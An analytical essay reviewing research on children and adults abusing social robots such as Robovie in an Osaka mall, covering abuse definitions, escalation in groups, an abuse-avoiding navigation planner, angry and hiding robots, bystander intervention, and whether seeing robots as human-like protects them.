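# Children's abuse of the Robovie robot in an Osaka mall and the debate on mistreating robots

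## What the children did to the robot, and what counted as abuse

Engineers build social robots to interact with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Many of these robots have a head, eyes and arms, and people tend to attribute human traits to them, such as feelings or intentions, which is called anthropomorphism. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, consider this tendency a key concept for understanding human-like robots. Most users receive social robots well, according to Kanda (2023), in *Moral interaction for social robots*. But some people insult the robot, stand in its way or hit it, and researchers call this robot abuse.

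In 2015, Dražen Brščić, Hiroyuki Kidokoro, Yoshitaka Suehiro and Takayuki Kanda, researchers at the Japanese institute ATR and at Osaka University, published a field study of robot abuse by children. They recorded what children did to a human-like robot in an Osaka shopping mall, worked out when abuse was likely, and programmed the robot to move away before the abuse began.

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) had already repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells a participant to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks. They put a robot in the learner's place. As the voltage rose, it shook its arms harder and begged the participant to stop. All 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's version with a human actor, 40% did, and the average participant stopped at 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues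 concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. They may well be right, but they compared students and staff of a Dutch technical university with Americans who had volunteered for Milgram some four decades earlier. Their participants also acted under orders and showed compassion for the robot while they did so. The experiment measured how far people will go under pressure, and did not test whether anyone would start abusing a robot without it.

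*How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) reported that young people at a public demonstration in South Korea met the robots with extreme curiosity and quite often with aggression. These were preliminary results from direct observation. The Osaka team added a written definition of abuse, a count of cases and a comparison with the children who behaved well.

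### The mall and the robot

The study took place in the ATC (Asia and Pacific Trade Center) mall. The team tracked pedestrians across about 900 square metres with 49 range sensors, which measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. This area included a quiet square and a busy passageway, so the researchers could watch the same robot in light and heavy foot traffic.

The robot was Robovie 2, a research machine with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. An operator controlled it remotely as it patrolled each of the two areas for two hours. When somebody blocked its path, it used a scripted line to ask politely to pass. If the person didn't move, it turned and went the other way, as IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes. Because of the script, every child got roughly the same response, which makes the cases easier to compare.

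The script may also have made the robot more fun to block. When a child stood in front of it, the robot spoke and then changed course. *Too good to be true* (2024), a field study in which several people stole from a robot or touched it aggressively, raises this worry about spoken protests in general, since an abuser who finds them funny may take a request to stop as a reason to go on. Brščić and colleagues did not run the patrol with a silent robot, so their data cannot show how much the script contributed.

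### Obstruction, insults and violence

Most of what the team classed as abuse falls under three types, including persistent obstruction and verbal abuse. One girl blocked the robot for 19 minutes, far longer than it takes to find out how a robot reacts to an obstacle. A boy said "You idiot" to the robot eight times.

The third type is physical violence. Children bent the robot's neck and hit it with plastic bottles, and IEEE Spectrum also mentions punching, kicking and shaking. Some of the violent scenes took place when the team had the robot in the mall but was not collecting data, so they can't be used to estimate how often violence happened during the patrols. None of the violence damaged the robot's hardware.

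The harm in Osaka was mainly that the robot could not do its job. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) describe other problems for operators of such robots in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*. A heavy robot may fall on somebody after a hard push, and abuse in public sets a bad example to other children.

### Testing the definition

Brščić and colleagues define robot abuse as persistent offensive action, or physical violence, that violates a robot's role or its human-like or animal-like nature. On this wording, a single act of violence is enough, but an offensive act such as blocking or name-calling has to persist. Blocking a patrol robot violates its role. Calling it an idiot hardly interferes with the patrol, but counts as abuse because the robot resembles a being that people should not insult.

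That part of the definition rests on an anthropomorphic view of the robot, and the researchers applied the same view in their coding. In doubtful cases, the coders asked whether they themselves would dislike the same treatment. This test is workable because observers can label behaviour without a theory of what goes on inside a robot, but it applies an adult's standard. A child who takes Robovie for a large toy and twists its head to see how the neck moves could be coded as abusive without intending any cruelty. The label "abuse" is therefore not evidence that the child saw the robot as human-like, or that the robot suffered.

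*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) differs from the Osaka definition by defining robot abuse as acts by users that resemble aggression between humans, from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction. Kicks and punches count under both definitions. The girl who blocked the robot for 19 minutes fits the Osaka definition, but less clearly the other, because blocking the robot does not much resemble an assault. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), a robot in a church ended its conversation with a group of visitors who kept straying off the subject, and one of them called it a sexist name. That counts as verbal harassment under the definition in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, but probably not as abuse under the Osaka definition, because the offence did not persist.

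Abuse of robots is most often compared to bullying. Psychologists who study bullying among schoolchildren usually require an intention to hurt, repetition, and an imbalance of power between bully and victim. Salvini and colleagues also require intention when they apply the word to robots, defining it as improper and violent behaviour intended to cause damage or to impede the robot's operation. The Osaka definition does not require intention, which seems sensible for an observational study. Observers can see a child block a robot but have to guess why, and Nishiwaki and colleagues note that children who explain their own abuse most often mention curiosity, enjoyment or peer pressure. The larger difference from bullying is that nobody has shown that Robovie can suffer, as a bullied child certainly does.

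"Vandalism" is a worse fit because it implies damage to property, and the children in Osaka caused none. In Vice's *When Humans Bully Robots, There Will Be Consequences*, Pericle Salvini compared robots with phone boxes, a frequent target of vandals, and pointed out that a vandalised robot is more dangerous because it moves. His point about safety is fair, but it leaves out the insults, which make sense only towards something that people treat as a social partner.

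Nishiwaki and colleagues distinguish abuse from one-off interactions out of curiosity, such as when a child steps in front of the robot once, watches it stop, and wanders off. The 2015 definition also excludes these interactions because it requires persistence. But persistence is a matter of degree, so careful people can disagree about a child who steps in front of the robot four times.

### Nineteen cases out of 185

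How often coders disagreed is something one can measure. Brščić and colleagues report a kappa of .714. Kappa compares the agreement between coders with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. By a common rule of thumb, values from .61 to .80 count as substantial agreement.

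The coding produced 19 cases of abuse among 185 interactions, or about 10%. Because abuse was rare, coders would often agree by chance. If two coders each rated all 185 interactions and labelled about a tenth of them as abuse, they would agree on roughly 82% by chance, and a kappa of .714 would mean that they agreed on about 95% in total. That would leave around ten interactions in dispute, which is few out of 185 but many compared with 19, so the count of abuse cases is a good but somewhat uncertain estimate.

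The abusive interactions differed from the rest in three ways:

| | Abuse | Other interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 238 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Other children present (mean) | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Parents present | 21% | 55% |

Abusive interactions lasted longer partly because offensive behaviour had to persist to count as abuse. Multiplying the mean lengths by the numbers of cases gives about 75 minutes of abuse and 111 minutes of everything else. Although one interaction in ten was abusive, abuse took up about 40% of the time that children spent with the robot.

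The figures on who was with the child are more informative, because the definition of abuse doesn't mention parents or other children. Parents were present in about 4 of the 19 abusive interactions and about 91 of the 166 others, so roughly 4% of interactions with a parent present were abusive, compared with roughly 17% of those without. Four cases is a very small number to draw conclusions from, and the gap has more than one possible explanation. Parents may restrain their children, or lead them away before a bit of blocking becomes persistent. Children who roam a mall without their parents may also be older, bolder, or more often out with friends. The number of other children is similarly hard to interpret, because a group may encourage a child's abuse, but a long and noisy scene around a robot also draws a crowd.

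### How one child's abuse went with another's

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) examined the order in which abuse develops, which averages over whole interactions cannot show. Extending work they published in 2020, they followed nine children who had committed serious abuse, such as kicking and punching, from each child's first encounter with the robot until the child left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a method that lays out the different paths by which people arrive at the same outcome. From the nine paths they drew a model with four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. For each stage they identified "social guides", events involving other people that seemed to push a child onward.

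They then looked for the same pattern in larger samples. For the first three stages they coded 12 hours of data covering 522 children who came into the area around the robot. For the last they used 40 hours of data, which included 363 children who had physically abused it. All five guides correlated with the behaviour they were supposed to promote:

| Stage | Social guide that went with it |
|---|---|
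| Approach | Other children were present |
| Mild abuse | Another child committed mild abuse |
| Physical abuse | Another child committed physical abuse |
| Severe abuse | Another child joined in; others encouraged the child |

In the 2020 version, which Kyoto University's *CREST project* summarises, the 12 hours of data confirmed four of the guides but not the last stage, joint action. The team confirmed that stage only when they analysed the larger set of children who had already become violent.

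At each step, children tended to do what other children around them were doing. In a 2022 talk at ATR, Yamada compared the escalation to bullying among people, which also worsens gradually. The team concluded that it is important to stop the first abusive act by a single child, because abuse becomes very hard to stop once many children have joined in.

The observations can't establish whether the model describes a chain of causes, because nobody assigned children to see others kick the robot or to be without a parent. Friends resemble each other, so a child who is inclined to kick a robot will often arrive with others who are too. A missing parent could free the whole group at the same moment. Bystanders may also start cheering because a child has already begun to hit harder. All nine children chosen for the model went on to serious abuse, so their paths show how a child can get there, but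 not what share of mildly abusive children become violent.

Being in a group does not always make children, or anyone else, treat a robot worse. In a study summarised by Kyoto University, Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Takayuki Kanda observed 2,714 people as a Robovie gave directions in a Japanese mall. Groups interacted with it more often, for longer and more positively than individuals did, and people followed the norms of the group they were in. This suggests that a group may amplify whatever its members are already doing, good or bad. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2024) also report that one of the people who had abused a leaflet-distributing robot later helped it.

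### Adults do it too

Several of these studies mainly involve children, but Nishiwaki and colleagues cite others that found abuse by adults as well. Adults apparently wrecked hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015. In 2026, within three weeks of Uber Eats delivery robots arriving in the same city, videos showed people sitting on them, covering them in graffiti and kicking one over, according to Billy Penn. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) places the toppling of one robot beside a trolley full of late-night karaoke singers, a very different setting from a mall full of unsupervised children.

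Adults may also attack robots for reasons that a seven-year-old lacks. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines the destruction of hitchBOT, a 2017 attack on a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco, and the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025. It argues that some such acts are political, part of wider struggles over public space and power.

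## How the robot predicted abuse and moved away

Brščić and colleagues first tried to stop the abuse by having the robot speak, using polite, emotional and strong wording, and by having it push its way through. None of this worked well. Spoken protests did little better in *Too good to be true*, where two people quickly walked away but most of the others touched the robot more, until the experimenters had to step in. Eight of the nine people who touched it pressed its power button repeatedly.

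The Osaka team therefore programmed their robot to leave before abuse began. To do this, the robot had to estimate how long a child would stay, how likely abuse was in that time, and where else in the mall it would be safer.

### Estimating the risk

The team modelled the length of an interaction with an exponential distribution, in which short interactions are common and long ones rare. If the mean is μ seconds, the probability that an interaction lasts longer than t seconds is:

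P(T > t) = e^(−t/μ)

Interactions are shorter on average when a parent is near or the crowd is dense. If the average is 60 seconds, which is roughly the figure for all 185 interactions in the patrol data, about 61% of interactions would last more than 30 seconds and about 4% would last more than 200 seconds.

Under an exponential distribution, a child who has stayed for five minutes is no closer to leaving than one who has just arrived. This keeps the simulation simple, but it fits the most stubborn children badly. With a mean of 60 seconds, the chance of a 19-minute interaction, such as the one with the girl who blocked the robot, would be about one in 180 million. Even with a mean of two minutes, it would be one in 13,000. The model probably underestimates how often children stay very long, which is when abuse is most likely.

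For the probability of abuse, p, the team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors to give the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.5935 × (other children) + 0.003218 × (seconds) − 3.084

If x stands for the right-hand side, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For a child who spends 30 seconds with the robot and has no other children around, x = 0.097 − 3.084 = −2.987, so p = 0.048. The same calculation gives the other values here:

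| Children in total | Time | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 0.048 |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 0.084 |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 0.23 |
| 2 | 200 seconds | 0.136 |

The 2015 paper gives 0.048 as the value for two children, but its coefficients produce that value for one child, so the example seems to miscount the children by one.

In this model, each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by about 1.8, and each additional minute a child stays multiplies them by about 1.2, so one more child raises the risk about as much as three more minutes. The probability of abuse reaches 50% after 16 minutes for a lone child, but after half a minute when five other children are around.

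The definition of abuse also partly explains the effect of time, because it requires offensive behaviour to persist, but it doesn't explain the effect of the number of children.

The formula for the probability of abuse does not include parents. They lower the estimated risk only by shortening the interaction, which has a modest effect. For two children, cutting the interaction from 200 seconds to 30 lowers the probability from 0.136 to 0.084. In the patrol data, abuse was about four times as common without a parent as with one. Either the model underestimates the effect of parents, or children with parents nearby also had fewer other children around them. With only 19 cases of abuse, the team could hardly have told these explanations apart.

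### Choosing where to go

The robot used simulation-based planning, which means that it simulated what would probably follow from each option and took the best one. It repeated these steps every second:

1. It listed possible destinations: its current goal, ten random places, and places near parents.
2. For each destination, it ran 50 simulations of the next 60 seconds. A simulator of pedestrian behaviour moved people around the mall, and the two statistical models supplied the length of interactions and the probability of abuse.
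3. It converted the summed probabilities of abuse into an expected speed in millimetres per second: 297 − 115 × (summed probabilities).
4. It multiplied the result for its current goal by 1.25 and headed for the destination with the highest score.

Even when no parents are in sight, this comes to 550 minutes of simulated mall activity, or more than nine hours, for every second of real time. The robot needed many runs because a single simulation might by chance contain no children or a crowd of them.

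The weight of 1.25 stops the robot from switching destinations every second over tiny differences, but it also makes the robot rather slow to leave. A destination with no risk of abuse scores 297, so the robot switches to it only if the current goal's expected speed is below about 238, which requires summed probabilities of more than 0.52.

Abuse counts in this calculation only because it slows the robot down. A punch carries the same penalty as a blocked path, and an insult that left the robot free to drive on would in principle carry none, although the model groups it with other abuse. The robot avoids groups of children for much the same reason that a navigation app routes drivers around traffic jams. This is a sensible design for a machine whose main problem in Osaka was that it couldn't get its work done. Nothing in the planner represents harm to the robot, so it is a mistake to read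 the escape as self-defence.

### The test in the mall

Brščić and colleagues tested the planner in the mall for 40 minutes and compared it with 40 minutes without it.

| | Without the planner | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 31 | 26 |
| Cases of abuse | 7 (23%) | 1 (4%) |
| Mean speed | 260.7 mm/s | 321.3 mm/s |

The team reported a chi-squared value of 4.11, which corresponds to a p-value of about .04. If the planner made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

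But the whole trial had only eight cases of abuse, and the chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable with such small numbers. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in every cell, and both expected counts for abuse are below that. Fisher's exact test doesn't need the approximation, and its two-sided version gives a p-value of about .06 for the same table. The difference between .04 and .06 is unimportant in itself, but it shows that a small change in the data could alter the result. Coders sometimes disagreed about what was abuse, and if they had rejected just one of the seven cases without the planner, chi-squared would have fallen to about 3.2 and p would have risen to about .08.

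Both tests also assume that the interactions are independent. Children in a mall copy each other, so a single rowdy group could account for several of the seven cases, and 40 minutes is too short for such chance events to average out. The planner probably did reduce abuse, because the difference was large and in the direction expected of a robot that avoids crowds of unsupervised children, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

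The robot moved 23% faster with the planner, but this gain is hard to interpret because its average speed of 321.3 mm/s is higher than the 297 mm/s that the formula gives for a robot with no risk of abuse. Something besides the lack of abuse must have helped, such as emptier surroundings, or else the formula was only a rough fit. Speed can also overstate the planner's success, because it counts movement away from the patrol route as well as movement along it. Nishiwaki and colleagues, two of whom were on the Osaka team, concede that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so its work was still disrupted.

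### Spoiling the fun

A robot can also discourage abuse by becoming boring instead of moving away. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presented a robot tortoise that pulls its head and limbs into its shell for 14 seconds when a child hits, kicks or lifts it. Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, the developers found significantly less abuse when Shelly hid for 14 seconds than when it didn't hide. Hiding for 7 seconds increased abuse because the children treated it as a reward. When Shelly hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

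Part of the effect came from the other children, who complained when one child hit Shelly and ended the game for everybody. In the Osaka mall, a crowd lost nothing when somebody blocked the robot, and may well have enjoyed watching. Shelly's developers had also told the children beforehand that the robot would get scared and hide if they abused it, but a robot on patrol can't warn every passer-by.

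One of the developers, Jason J. Choi, told IEEE Spectrum that verbal warnings and attempts to escape tend to excite children's curiosity and keep the abuse going. Escaping still worked in the Osaka trial, plausibly because the planner made the robot leave before abuse began, so children couldn't make a game of kicking it and watching it flee. Nobody has compared early and late escapes directly.

Shelly's method suits a toy better than a patrol robot, because a patrol robot that shuts down stops patrolling, which is also what a child achieves by blocking it. Choi suggested that a service robot could normally greet people and stop greeting them when it detects abuse. Withdrawal can also backfire, as it may have with the church robot in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*.

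### Calling on bystanders

*Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot could get people nearby to defend it. Each of 48 adults did a memory task alongside an actor posing as another participant. When the actor made mistakes, he insulted a small toy robot called Cozmo, then shook it and finally knocked it over. Depending on the condition, Cozmo did not react, shut down for 15 seconds, or made sad and angry sounds and movements.

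Forty-five of the 48 participants set the robot upright again, 38 of them in front of the actor. More than half made a comment that discouraged the abuse, but none explicitly told the actor to stop. The robot's response did not detectably change how many people intervened. But the shutdown distressed participants more than the emotional display did, and they rated the verbal mistreatment as worse. Five people said the emotional robot was annoying.

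The figure of 45 out of 48 overstates how much protection a robot could expect. Picking up a toy is easy, and the actor posed no threat to the participants. Their motives were also mixed. Many felt bad for Cozmo, but others wanted the task to continue or worried about being billed, and one said, "I don't have robot repair money." In the mall, the nearest bystanders were often other children, and Yamada and colleagues found that they tended to go along with the abuse.

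Other robots may help. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans From Abusing Other Robots* describes a Yale University experiment in which people were more likely to step in when bystander robots reacted emotionally to another robot's mistreatment. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that both this experiment and Tan's took place in a laboratory, with small robots and only two people present.

A robot could also appeal to the abuser's conscience. According to heise's *Study*, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University found that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretends to be in pain. Some participants shook the robot because the researchers had asked them to, so their guilt does not show that a whimper would have stopped a child who chose to shake a robot.

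### The angry robot

People usually get angry when someone keeps obstructing them, and Nishiwaki and colleagues gave a robot the same reaction. They showed ten members of their laboratory videos of abuse from the Osaka study and asked how they would behave in the robot's place. They used the answers to design three kinds of anger. The furious robot swung its arm and spoke loudly, fast and at a high pitch. The quiet robot looked down and spoke in a lower voice, as if holding back. The scolding robot lectured in adult language that was slightly too hard for a child.

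The robot's anger ran on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 2 points for every second of obstruction and fell by half a point for every second without it. Mild anger started at 65 and strong anger at 95, so a calm robot became mildly angry after about 33 seconds of obstruction and strongly angry after about 48. It needed more than a minute to cool down from its maximum.

Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each met the robot, a Robovie of the same type as in Osaka, in four six-minute sessions. In one session the robot stayed calm and only repeated its requests, and in each of the others it showed one kind of anger. It wore a different hat and name tag each time to suggest that it was a new robot. A student working with the researchers first stood in the robot's way and asked the child to do the same, then withdrew to a corner. The researchers counted how often the child stepped in front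 of the robot after that.

Children obstructed the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a reduction of 37% (p = .011). Quiet and scolding anger had no significant effect. None of the three significantly changed the total time children spent obstructing the robot (p = .179), arguably the measure that matters for a patrol robot, apparently because a few children kept going for a very long time whatever the robot did.

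The researchers had expected scolding to work best, since earlier research found that people are less likely to abuse a robot that seems intelligent. The children did rate the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious one, but this made no difference to the obstruction. The researchers suspect that fury worked because it frightened the children. In interviews, nine children called the furious robot scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot, so fear is at best part of the explanation. Curiosity often outweighed such feelings. One child said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity," and 13 of the 23 mentioned being curious or amused.

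This is better evidence than the Osaka trial in one respect, because each child met every version of the robot in a balanced order. But an adult had invited the children to obstruct it, in a small room where its patrol had no obvious purpose. The children also took part one at a time, because the aim was to stop abuse before others joined in. It is still unknown whether displays of fury would deter a group of friends or entertain them.

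### Whether a robot should frighten children

Nishiwaki and colleagues give a case for letting robots get angry, though they do not treat their result as permission to build such robots. Anger may prevent serious abuse, and people accept that a dog will get angry if they keep poking it. Developers already give robots other artificial emotions, so a ban on this one needs a reason. The opposing view is that a robot should never scare or hurt people, even if that is the best way to stop abuse, and that adults should teach children to behave better instead. Another question is who would be responsible if a robot badly frightened a child.

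The researchers recommend that the robot get angry slowly, only at children who persistently ignore polite requests, and preferably after other methods have failed. In a school, they would want parents and teachers to agree first. This seems right, and the case for anger in a mall is even weaker, because anger prevented fewer than two obstructions per six-minute session and did not reliably save the robot any time. That is a small benefit for scaring a seven-year-old, especially when the robot could leave. The case for anger is stronger for a heavy robot that might fall on somebody.

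Similar worries apply to the robot in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (2025), which builds up "dislike" as a person comes too close, then avoids the person or pushes them away. Its designers require contact to be painless and warn that rejection by a familiar robot could be a shock. They have not yet tested the design with users.

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues looked for a way to get people to obey robots without fearing them, and cited children's abuse of robots as one reason. In their experiment, 942 people watched online videos of a robot whose behaviour, such as holding an open-ended conversation, suggested that it had unusual abilities or a human operator. They complied with more of its requests, even though they rated its authority lower. The experiment tested whether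 people follow instructions from a video, which is very different from stepping aside in a mall while friends are watching.

In the most recent test, *How Can Signs on Public Robots Prevent Robot Bullying*, Pollmann, Layer and colleagues (2026) showed people a cleaning robot in virtual reality with one of three kinds of sticker. The stickers hinted at surveillance and legal consequences, told people to keep away, or appealed to their feelings. With all three, participants reported that they would tend to act against bullying. The emotional sticker drew the most attention and made the robot seem most human, while people understood the legal one quickly and with little effort. Stickers are cheap and frighten nobody, but the study recorded only what people said they would do. In *Preventing Exploration*, a design guide for robots in public places, Layer and Pollmann advise keeping such messages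 subtle when somebody is just curious, because interrupting them is not urgent. For kicks and blows, they say in *Reaction to physical assault* that the robot itself should try to stop the attack.

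## Whether seeing a robot as human-like protects it

Emotional stickers and robots that pretend to be in pain both rest on the assumption that people who see a robot as human-like will feel for it and spare it. There is some evidence for this. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) lists experiments in which a name, a human-like appearance or a show of distress made people more protective of a robot. In one, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over a tower it had just built. They were less likely to insist when the robot protested emotionally than when it stayed silent.

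But "human-like" can mean several things. A child may believe that a robot looks like a person, as a shop-window dummy does, that it perceives what people do to it, as a burglar alarm can, or that it suffers. Belief in suffering gives the most obvious reason to stop, but only to a child who cares, since playground bullies usually know that they are hurting someone.

### Asking the children who hit it

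Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues asked children in the mall what they believed about the robot. They published initial results in 2015 and a fuller account in 2016. Over 13 days of observation, they obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes their list of serious abuse, which includes kicking, punching, folding the robot's arms and bending its joints.

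Of these children, 74% called the robot human-like and 13% called it machine-like. About half thought it could perceive the abuse. IEEE Spectrum reports that half held a stronger belief, that the abuse was "stressful or painful" for the robot. When the researchers asked the children why they had abused the robot, 35% mentioned enjoyment, 22% curiosity and 17% the influence of others.

Nomura and colleagues concluded that the children knew the robot was human-like but did not empathise with it. This fits the children's answers and rules out the simplest version of the claim, that nobody who sees a robot as human-like will hit it. The children's motives even suggest that seeing a robot as human-like in some ways encourages abuse. A child who is curious about how a robot will react has to believe that it can react, and a robot that responds to a punch is more interesting to punch than an object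 that doesn't.

The interviews cannot show whether seeing a robot as human-like makes abuse less likely, because the researchers interviewed only abusers. Suppose one child in ten abuses the robot, roughly the rate per interaction in the patrol data, and 74% of the abusers see it as human-like. If 95% of the other children also see it that way, the risk of abuse is about 8% among children who find the robot human-like and 37% among those who don't. If only half of the other children do, the risks are about 14% and 5%. The 74% figure is therefore compatible with abuse being much less likely among children who see the robot as human-like, and also with it being more likely.

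The sample was also small. With 23 children, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 87% for the 74%, and about 31% to 69% for the half who believed the robot could perceive things or feel pain. Young children are also not very reliable at explaining their behavior afterwards. If an adult has just seen a six-year-old punch a robot, the child may say the punch hurt it because that is what adults usually want to hear.

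### Darling and the upside-down Furby

Kate Darling, who researched robot ethics at the MIT Media Lab, brought the Osaka study to a wide audience with her 2015 article for IEEE Spectrum. She compared it with a test by the radio show Radiolab, which had asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a furry toy robot) upside down. The Furby protested loudly. The children held the doll for a long time and quickly let go of the hamster. They knew the Furby was a toy, but said they worried about hurting it.

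Darling reconciled the two results by suggesting that people may learn empathy for other beings as they grow up, and she noted that the Osaka findings resemble some psychological research on children who abuse animals. She wrote that adults, especially empathic ones, tend to hold back from mistreating a robot whose reactions seem lifelike. She also took comfort from hitchBOT, because strangers had helped it travel thousands of miles and its destruction prompted a great deal of support.

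Nearly everyone who met hitchBOT treated it kindly, but one attack ended its trip, so average empathy is a poor guide to a robot's safety. The Furby test also differs from the mall in more than the children's ages, because Radiolab asked the children to hold the toy upside down, whereas the children in Osaka chose to hit the robot, often with friends around.

### The robot in the closet

If empathy for robots grows with age, older children should object more to mistreating one. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had already collected relevant evidence with another Robovie for *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), which studied 90 American children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15.

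Each child spent about 15 minutes with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled. It shook hands, talked about coral, asked for help with a ball that blocked its way, and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. During a guessing game, an experimenter interrupted and told Robovie it had to go into the closet. The robot objected, saying that this was unfair, its feelings were hurt and it was scared of the dark. The experimenter replied that it was just a robot and led it away by the arm. Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

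In the interviews, 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings, and 54% said it was not all right to put it in the closet. Almost all (98%) objected to doing the same to a person, and none objected to putting away a broom. But 88% agreed with the robot's complaint that it was unfair to cut short its turn in the game.

The children granted Robovie far fewer rights. Only 14% said a person could not own it and 11% that a person could not sell it, while 33% would have let it vote and 42% would have paid it for teaching. When the researchers asked about aliens finding only robots on Earth, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie. This may mean that children feel differently about a robot with no human owner, but the wording also changed, from whether somebody *can* sell it to whether selling it is *all right*.

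The answers varied with age, although not in the direction that Darling's explanation suggests:

| Share of children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Its complaint of unfairness was right | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| It should receive pay for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% |

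On a 14-point scale of moral standing, the 9- and 12-year-olds together averaged 8.59 and the 15-year-olds 5.60. This is evidence against the idea that older children care more about robots, but it doesn't disprove it, since a teenager may be less convinced that a robot has feelings and still be much better at holding back from hitting it.

The children's beliefs about Robovie's mind did not determine how they thought people should treat it. Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their pattern of answers on three scales, which measured whether they saw Robovie as a mental, social and moral being. About a third scored high on all three. Nearly another third saw it as a mental and social being but gave it only a moderate moral score. A group of eight children gave it a high moral score but moderate to low scores on the other two scales.

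### Why the closet and the mall look so different

The children Nomura interviewed were five to nine and the youngest in the closet study were nine, but this age difference may not explain the contrast. If the trend in the table continued below nine, the children in the mall would have been at least as sure as the others that mistreating Robovie was wrong. Younger children may well have less self-control, which would explain why they act against their beliefs, but neither study measured it.

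Acquaintance is a more promising explanation. The children in the closet study had talked and played with Robovie and had just heard it say that it was scared. The children in the mall didn't know Robovie, which asked them to step aside. Kahn and colleagues designed their session to build a relationship with the robot but had no comparison group without that relationship, so it's unclear how much acquaintance mattered.

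The children in the closet study also had no friends with them, whereas children in the mall tended to copy each other's abuse. The absence of friends probably matters as well, but it is not enough to make a child considerate. The children who met the angry robot of Nishiwaki and colleagues had no friends with them either and still obstructed it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues asked ordinary children to judge what an adult had done, while Nomura's team asked a selected group of abusers about what they had done themselves. The children in the closet study had no real opportunity to abuse Robovie, and some of them might have done so in a mall. They could have defended it, but hardly any did. While the robot was pleading, 1% of the children gave a short spoken response and 3% gave a longer one, and some of these responses were exclamations such as "Woah!"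 Their silence shows that a child's disapproval may do little to protect a robot, but it doesn't show indifference, because it takes courage for a nine-year-old to contradict an adult in a laboratory.

### Intelligence, mind and the hammer

Experiments with adults can separate some of these beliefs, because researchers can vary what people think about a robot. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, an early attempt, Bartneck and Hu (2008) gave 25 design students a small crawling robot that followed the light of a torch. For some students, both of the robot's light sensors worked well. For others, the researchers turned one sensor down so that the robot steered badly and looked stupid. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it couldn't pass on its genes to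 the next generation.

Students hit the smarter robot fewer times (p = .045), but this is weak evidence of mercy. They had been told to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving, so one hard blow would count as gentler than four hesitant taps. The robot's intelligence had no significant effect on how badly they damaged it or how many pieces it broke into. Bartneck and Hu had planned to measure how long people hesitated, which would have been more informative, but a camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound. The robot also looked like a bug, so the experiment tested the effect of perceived intelligence, not resemblance to people.

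*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) examined verbal abuse of virtual robots. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they responded to it, but how human-like the robot was did not predict aggression. This supports distinguishing a robot's resemblance to humans from the mind people attribute to it. However, the link between attributed mind and aggression is a correlation, and causation could run the other way. People who want to insult somebody often convince themselves first that the victim doesn't feel much, and they may do the same with a robot.

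Keijsers and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 by telling people in an online experiment either that a robot could think and feel or that it only appeared to. The 193 participants read about somebody mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off. Those told that it could think and feel condemned the treatment slightly more than the others did (3.27 versus 2.96 on a seven-point scale, p = .034).

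In a second experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized toy robot, after reading one of the two descriptions. They again condemned mistreatment more if they had read that Vector had a mind (3.98 against 3.57 on a five-point scale, p = .042). Before asking about mistreatment, the researchers had them choose a review to display beside Vector at an open day. Two of the four reviews were condescending. People who believed that Vector had a mind were no less likely to pick one of these, and people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to pick one.

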